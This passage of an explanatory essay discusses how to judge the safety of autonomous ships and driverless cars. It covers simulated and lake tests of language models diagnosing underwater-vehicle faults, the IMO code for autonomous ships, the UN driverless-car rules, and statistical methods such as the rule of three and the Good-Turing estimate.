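If the generators fail independently, two extra ones raise the chance of completing the voyage from 64% to about 97%. If there is also a 5% chance that dirty fuel stops all of them, the figure falls to about 92%, and a fifth generator would hardly improve it. Protecting the ship against dirty fuel would require separate tanks, or a battery large enough to get it to safety.

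DARPA christened the Defiant in August 2025 and planned a long trial at sea before passing it to the Navy. The most informative results would be how many components failed, how often the remaining ones were enough to keep the ship going, and how often people had to go aboard. A voyage without failures would reveal little about the ship's ability to recover from them.

### Language models as fault-finders

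A language model might supply some of the knowledge that nobody wrote into a ship's rules. Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026) tested this in *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* with 480 simulated faults on an autonomous underwater vehicle. The vehicle's ordinary software steered, and a language model took part only after a monitor detected something abnormal. The model received sensor readings and an engineering reference, but no hint about the cause. It had to rank possible faults, decide whether to continue or abort, and write a new mission file.

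The fault was a weight that had slid forward inside the hull, as a battery once did on a real vehicle. This pushes the nose down, and the elevator, a horizontal fin at the stern, has to push it back up. The elevator could correct a shift in the vehicle's centre of gravity of up to 2.4 centimetres at cruising speed and up to 4 centimetres during the descent, when the higher speed gave the fin more force. The researchers tested shifts of half a centimetre, where the vehicle should continue, and 5 centimetres, where it should drop a weight and float to the surface.

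| Model | True cause among its top three | Continued correctly, small shift (cruise / descent) | Aborted correctly, large shift (cruise / descent) | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85–90% | 93% / 90% | 100% / 33% | 79% |
| gpt-oss | 10–28% | 53% / 27% | 93% / 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 | 30–42% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 50% |
| Nemotron | 60–78% | 3% / 7% | 97% / 83% | 48% |

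A program that always aborted would have made the right decision in half of the trials. Gemma was also right in half, and Nemotron in slightly fewer, even though Nemotron was the best of the three smaller models at finding the cause.

GPT-5.5 was the best at both tasks overall, but it made the most dangerous mistakes. In 20 of the 30 trials with a large shift during descent, it continued the mission even though the vehicle could not control its pitch. The fault was harder to recognise during descent because the vehicle was supposed to be pointing down and getting deeper. But the right decision did not require a full diagnosis, because if the elevator is at its limit and the nose is still too low, the vehicle has lost control of its pitch, whatever the cause. Halba and colleagues recommend that conventional software calculate how much control remains and check critical decisions.

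Some of the smaller models diagnosed a broken elevator even though its measured angle matched its commands. The Manawanui's crew made a similar mistake when they blamed the thrusters. gpt-oss often did careful calculations, but only after choosing the wrong cause.

The best model, GPT-5.5, would also be the hardest to use because it runs in a data centre, which a vehicle under sea ice can't contact. The smaller models could run on board, but they took between 45 seconds and about four minutes to finish on a desktop graphics card. Even a small model can also more than double the power that an efficient vehicle uses when idle. A vehicle travelling at cruising speed with its nose 30° down would descend about 140 metres in four minutes, so its ordinary software would have to make it safe before the model finished.

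These success rates are for one kind of fault, in simulation, with a reference that covered the relevant physics. They are not evidence that the models could diagnose a fault that the reference left out.

### A missing rudder in a lake

*LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a language-model planner on a real vehicle. The researchers put the vehicle in a calm lake without its lower rudder and commanded a turn with a radius of 4 metres, which it could no longer make. When the vehicle had strayed more than 3 metres from its route for five consecutive readings, the software requested a new plan from the language model.

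The model proposed a radius of 12 metres and a speed of 1 knot, down from 2. A separate program checked that the route stayed clear of the lake's edge, that the speed was within limits, and that the turn was no tighter than the damaged vehicle could manage, a radius the researchers estimated at about 10 metres. As in runtime assurance, the vehicle would follow the model's plan only if it passed conventional checks. The plan passed at the first attempt, and the vehicle finished its mission.

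Chen and colleagues describe only one run with the fault. It succeeded, but one run is too few to estimate a useful success rate, since a method that works half the time would have a 50% chance of the same result. The fault was also easy to find because a sensor reported whether the rudder was healthy. A fixed rule such as "if the vehicle misses a turn, slow down and turn more widely" might have worked just as well. The lake test can't show whether the language model was better than such a rule, because it compared the damaged vehicle only with an undamaged one.

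The undamaged vehicle raised no false alarms, but it strayed up to 2.8 metres from its route, just 20 centimetres short of the alarm limit. A little wind or current might have triggered one. The language model also ran on a computer ashore, and the whole lake had mobile coverage. The researchers plan to move the model aboard, which the remote missions they have in mind would require.

### What a vehicle needs to recover by itself

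These trials support five design requirements, some more strongly than others. The evidence for independent sensing and spare capacity includes real breakdowns, while the case for reversible actions relies more on reasoning about examples such as the lee shore.

The software needs to measure what each part is doing as well as track what it was told to do. A rudder sensor, a compass and a position source that doesn't rely on satellites can together distinguish a jammed rudder from a false reading, using the same consistency checks that detect a wrong position. Remote Agent's failure suggests that something outside the main software should also check whether that software is still working.

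**Self-models.** The vehicle needs a model of what it can do now, which may be much less than when it set out. In the lake, the important number was the turning radius with one rudder missing. For a ship, the model should include stopping distance, drift, remaining power and the force each thruster can produce. If the software can't identify the damage, it can make a small test movement and update the model from the result.

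Software can only choose among alternatives that physically exist. *SUAVE* (2023), a simulated test case for vehicles that inspect pipelines, includes thruster failures but also provides a recovery state in which the thrusters work again. A real ship with a broken propeller shaft can't recover this way, so it needs another way to steer, ideally with its own power supply, and gear already rigged for anchoring and towing.

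**Reversible actions.** While the cause is uncertain, the software should prefer steps it can undo, such as slowing down, starting a spare pump or calling a tug. It also needs a deadline for harder choices. The ship off the lee shore can keep trying its pumps for 45 minutes, but once it reaches water where the anchor can hold, waiting longer only brings it closer to the shore. Finding safe places in advance, as in FORTRESS, would make that deadline easier to calculate.

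The software must have the authority to abandon a delivery or survey without waiting for permission that may never arrive. Where possible, a measurable condition should trigger that decision, such as a rudder that no longer controls the heading or too little power to reach port. GPT-5.5's mistakes during descent are a reason not to leave the decision to a language model alone.

The limit also has to allow for minor faults. Gemma always aborted, so it never lost a vehicle to the large shift, but it also ended every mission that could safely have continued. An owner whose ships turned back for every minor fault would be tempted to switch the function off, as the VICAR 602's operators switched off collision avoidance when it got in their way.

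## Rules, statistics and what would count as proof

An owner is less free to switch off an inconvenient safety function if the ship's approval depends on it. Since 1 July 2026, flag states (the countries that register ships) have had an international code for approving ships with automated or remote functions. The code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" instead of "must".

### What the IMO code requires

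The code IMO adopted applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and only where the flag state considers existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships in non-commercial service. It would not have covered the SP-48 on Lake Erie, a government boat less than 5 metres long. IMO invites governments to apply the code to ships under 500 gross tonnage "as far as practicable".

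| Subject | Provision in the adopted text |
|---|---|
| Master | One human master is responsible at any given time. The master may be ashore, but should be aboard if anyone else is. |
| Design limits | Each automated system should be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain. A critical system should trigger an alert when it leaves the domain or is about to. |
| Fallback | A ship that leaves its operational envelope should enter a predefined fallback state. |
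| Notice | The ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state and while it remains in one. A separate alert covers a ship that can't enter one. |
| Override | The override should be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate. |

The provision on the master rules out keeping a few engineers aboard to make repairs while the master commands from ashore.

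An independent override might not have saved the Manawanui, because the crew could already switch off the autopilot but didn't know it was on. Under another provision, which is more relevant to this problem, both the ship and the remote operations centre should clearly show where control currently lies. That might also have helped the people who tested Semantic Lookout and weren't sure who was steering.

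Under the code, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control, but there is no figure for ample time. In the survey of captains, the average answer for an emergency was 2.9 minutes. A flag state could reasonably ask an owner to prove that the ship can stay safe for at least that long after an alert, and for longer if one operator oversees several ships.

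The code also deals with part of the burning-boat problem. Each ship should have a plan that enables its master to help people in distress. Neves da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* connects this to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires states to make masters give such help. But a master ashore can't help people on a burning boat if the ship's software has labelled it "boat" and ignored the fire. The code's closest provision to a test for this is that trials should cover "incorrect and unexpected inputs", which the testers have to think of.

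Flag states will keep judging each project separately. Kasimatis, in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, lists the evidence an owner needs: a description of the operation, its hazards and limits, the fallback arrangements, and test results. Kasimatis writes for DNV, which certifies ships and has its own methods for assessing such evidence. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), governments will use experience with the voluntary code to write a binding one. IMO expects to adopt the binding code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

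### Can a supervised ship be fully autonomous?

The code defines "autonomous" equipment as able to determine its actions without human intervention under specified conditions. It also requires human oversight. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that these provisions seem to contradict each other and questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

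Friedman worked from an advanced draft because the final text was not yet public. One of her supporting points is that the draft required a minimum number of people on board, but the adopted text allows remote operators to fill the required posts. She also asked whether systems ashore could run a ship without any people. The adopted text defines a remote operator as a "qualified person", which suggests they could not, although software may carry out or supervise individual control actions.

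Her main objection is harder to dismiss. The best reply is that the code applies the word "autonomous" to processes and equipment, and describes a ship only as independent of people "to a varying degree". On this reading, there is no contradiction in a supervised ship having an autonomous function, such as a collision-avoidance system that chooses every turn by itself while a person watches. But a ship with no supervision, level 8 on Rødseth's scale, can't comply with the code. IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)* page still refers to "fully autonomous" ships, which is misleading if readers take it to mean that nobody is responsible for watching them.

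Neves da Luz considers it more urgent to address what he calls a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible on paper but lacks the information, time or means to control the ship. The pilot of the SP-48, who was at home with the boat's cameras off, was in a similar position. Neves da Luz wants governments to use the voluntary period to test broken connections, competing alerts from several ships and overrides under time pressure. Governments may learn more from near misses and failed interventions than from counting voyages without an accident.

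### Rules for driverless cars

Unlike the rules for ships, the UN rules for cars don't require anyone to be ready to take over. This difference is defensible because a car can usually stop within seconds, while a ship often can't stop safely at all.

The UN vehicle forum adopted identical rules for self-driving cars under two agreements on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept cars approved in one another's territory. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A forum official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote. The two agreements may explain the difference.

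UN rules require a driverless car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, WAM reports. Manufacturers must have audited safety management, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the draft rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests. The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they are not "the definitive validation of this technology".

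In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but set no minimum for how well software drives. NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls, but it doesn't approve driving software before companies use it. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, as California did when it banned Waymo from freeways. The American vote in June commits the government to consider the UN rules for its own law, but not to adopt them.

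### How many miles without a death

None of these rules sets a number of miles or voyages after which a company may remove the person. Statisticians can at least calculate how much evidence a given claim needs.

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently, the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, set the probability to 5%:

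e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

Under the **rule of three**, after n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that a fleet is no worse, its operator therefore needs n = 3/0.000000012, or 250 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with a slightly lower death rate, and got 275 million miles. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

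Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so it covers 250 million miles in about 14 months. That distance is enough only if there are no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles and two raise it to 525 million, so a safe fleet can easily fail the test through bad luck.

| Fleet's true death rate | Chance of no deaths in 250 million miles |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
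| Half | 22% |
| One fifth | 55% |
| One tenth | 74% |

Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous. The operator also has to decide in advance which deaths count, since a speeding driver could kill someone by hitting a stopped taxi. If a sober, competent driver's fatality rate is half the average, showing this way that a fleet meets the UN standard would take 500 million miles.

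### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The rule of three puts a limit on harm of every kind together. It gives no indication of how many kinds of event a fleet has still to meet. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, addresses that question:

Chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all incidents recorded

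Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 incidents, and 40 of them are the only one of their type. The estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

Shuffling the 10,000 incidents into a random order shows why this works. The last incident is of a type not seen in the 9,999 before it only if that type occurs once in the whole record. There are 40 such incidents, so the chance that one of them comes last is 40 in 10,000. The next real incident should have nearly the same chance of being new, provided it comes from the same mixture of roads, weather and traffic.

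Even if each incident has only a 0.4% chance of being of a new kind, new kinds can still appear often. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and records an incident every 10,000 miles, it has 400 incidents a week, of which 1.6 on average will be of a new kind.

The result also depends on how people sort the incidents. If a reviewer files a mattress, a fallen tree and a burning car under "obstacle", fewer types will occur only once than if each has its own category. The company should set the categories before counting and base them on the response each event requires. The estimate leaves out incidents that nobody recorded, such as a hazard the car drove past without detecting. It also doesn't distinguish a harmless new event from one that could kill somebody.

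### Updates, new cities and small fleets

Both methods assume that the future resembles the past. A software update weakens that assumption, because the old version drove the earlier miles. If Waymo updated its software every month and counted only miles on the current version, it would have about 17 million miles for each version. With no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 17 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

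Resetting the mileage count to zero after every update is too strict when most of the program hasn't changed. Developers can replay old recordings through the new version and check that it still handles them. However, a replay can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different manoeuvre, and a change that fixes one problem may cause another. Engineers have to judge how much the miles driven before an update should count, because the formulas don't determine this.

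The mix of events differs from city to city. A record from Phoenix contains few icy hills or trams, so its 0.4% would be too low for a city that has both. Waymo's move from city streets to freeways also changed the mix, and the construction-zone failures soon followed.

Shipping provides far less data than robotaxis do. Suppose ordinary cargo ships have one serious collision or grounding every 200 ship-years. To show that crewless ships are no worse, their owners would need 600 ship-years without one, which would take a fleet of 20 ships 30 years. Miles driven by robotaxis of the same model can reasonably be added together because the cars share software and sensors. Ship-years are harder to combine because ships differ in hull, engines, cargo and route, and a year in the open ocean is poor evidence of how safely a ship would navigate a crowded strait.

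Kasimatis notes that the Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship in Norway, has operated under human supervision since 2022. Even if it had no serious accidents in four years, the upper bound on its serious accident rate would be 0.75 a year. That record would also cover the ship and its supervisors together, so it couldn't justify removing the supervisors.

### Safety cases and unknown hazards

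Mileage alone can't settle whether automated vehicles are safe, so regulators increasingly ask for a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN rules, describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the adopted rules are built around a safety case.

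A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. "The taxi is safe near roadworks" might rest on claims that it recognises closed lanes, that it slows down when unsure, and that remote staff answer in time. Each needs its own evidence. If one claim turns out to be false, the company can see which conclusions depended on it.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that road vehicles cause when nothing in them has failed, such as when a camera works but its software mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazards and reduce the risk from each. They look for unknown hazards with long drives, randomised simulations and monitoring after sale, and treat any they find the same way. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

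UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists many topics that developers must consider and requires an independent assessment. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the claim about closed lanes, an indicator might be how many closed lanes a car enters per thousand it encounters. That indicator would have quickly shown that Waymo's construction-zone recall hadn't solved the problem.

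These standards mostly help developers manage what they don't know about hazards, rather than measure it. A developer who follows ISO 21448 can set a target such as a million miles without a new hazard, but that number comes from the rule of three and has the same limits. An indicator under UL 4600 can count surprises only after they happen. Neither standard can quantify hazards that no test drive or simulation has produced, so an engineer could follow both carefully and still not anticipate a motorboat on fire beside the channel.

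A company that looks for surprises, records them and agrees beforehand which results would make it stop is likely to discover a mistake sooner than one that only counts crashes. But the company writes the argument itself and has a financial interest in its conclusion, so much depends on the assessor's independence and access to the records.

### Koopman's objections and the developers' replies

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long criticised the idea that companies can test-drive automated cars until they have found and fixed every problem. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), he argued that this approach fails if most surprises come from a huge number of different types, each extremely rare.

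A fleet that met one dangerous surprise per million miles would meet about 100 in 100 million miles. If there were only ten equally common types, the fleet would almost certainly meet all of them, and its engineers could fix them. If there were 100,000, nearly all of the 100 surprises would be different, and fixing every one would remove only 0.1% of the danger. Engineers could tell these cases apart with the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the number of types seen exactly once. That would be almost none in the first case and nearly every type the fleet met in the second.

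Developers can reply that they don't address surprises one by one. A car that has learned to slow down for anything large in its lane can handle a sofa, a horse or a fallen sign without separate training on each. This is a good answer where one cautious response suits many events, but it works less well when the right response depends on the event, as with a person trapped under the car or a diver flag.

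Koopman also objects to judging safety by the average number of deaths. He and the legal scholar William Widen have argued that a fleet could save lives overall and still be unacceptable if it drove negligently or moved risk onto a vulnerable group. An example would be a robotaxi that has an excellent crash record but passes school buses while children are boarding. This objection seems right, and it is a reason to require separate evidence of safety around school buses, emergency scenes and roadworks.

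Waymo's main reply on statistics is that injuries are much more common than deaths, so they give useful results sooner, and its taxis have had far fewer injuries than human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2021) also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but human drivers caused all of the original crashes, so they include none of the new mistakes that software might make.

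Supporters of early deployment add that people keep dying in ordinary crashes while proof is gathered. Kalra and David Groves made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The argument is strong only once there is good evidence that the cars are safer, and it is weaker for cargo ships, where removing the crew's supervision may not prevent many deaths.

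### Evidence for removing the supervisor

To measure what the supervisor contributes, an operator needs to know what would have happened if nobody had stepped in.

A shipowner could keep the supervisor and record every dangerous encounter, every intervention and what the software was about to do. Independent experts would judge whether each intervention was necessary. This would produce results much faster than waiting for accidents. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied encounters in which the software needed no help would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1 in 1,000 for encounters of that kind. The owner could add staged encounters with real boats, including some that the software's developers had no part in choosing.

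The supervisor could then give up one duty at a time, starting where a fallback has the most room to work, such as open water in good weather. Someone might watch continuously in harbour but only answer alerts at sea. The IMO code already covers part of this by calling for a new risk assessment when the division of work changes, and for logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the software and the operators did. After a major software update or a change to a new route, the supervisor should resume any duties given up until the owner has new evidence.
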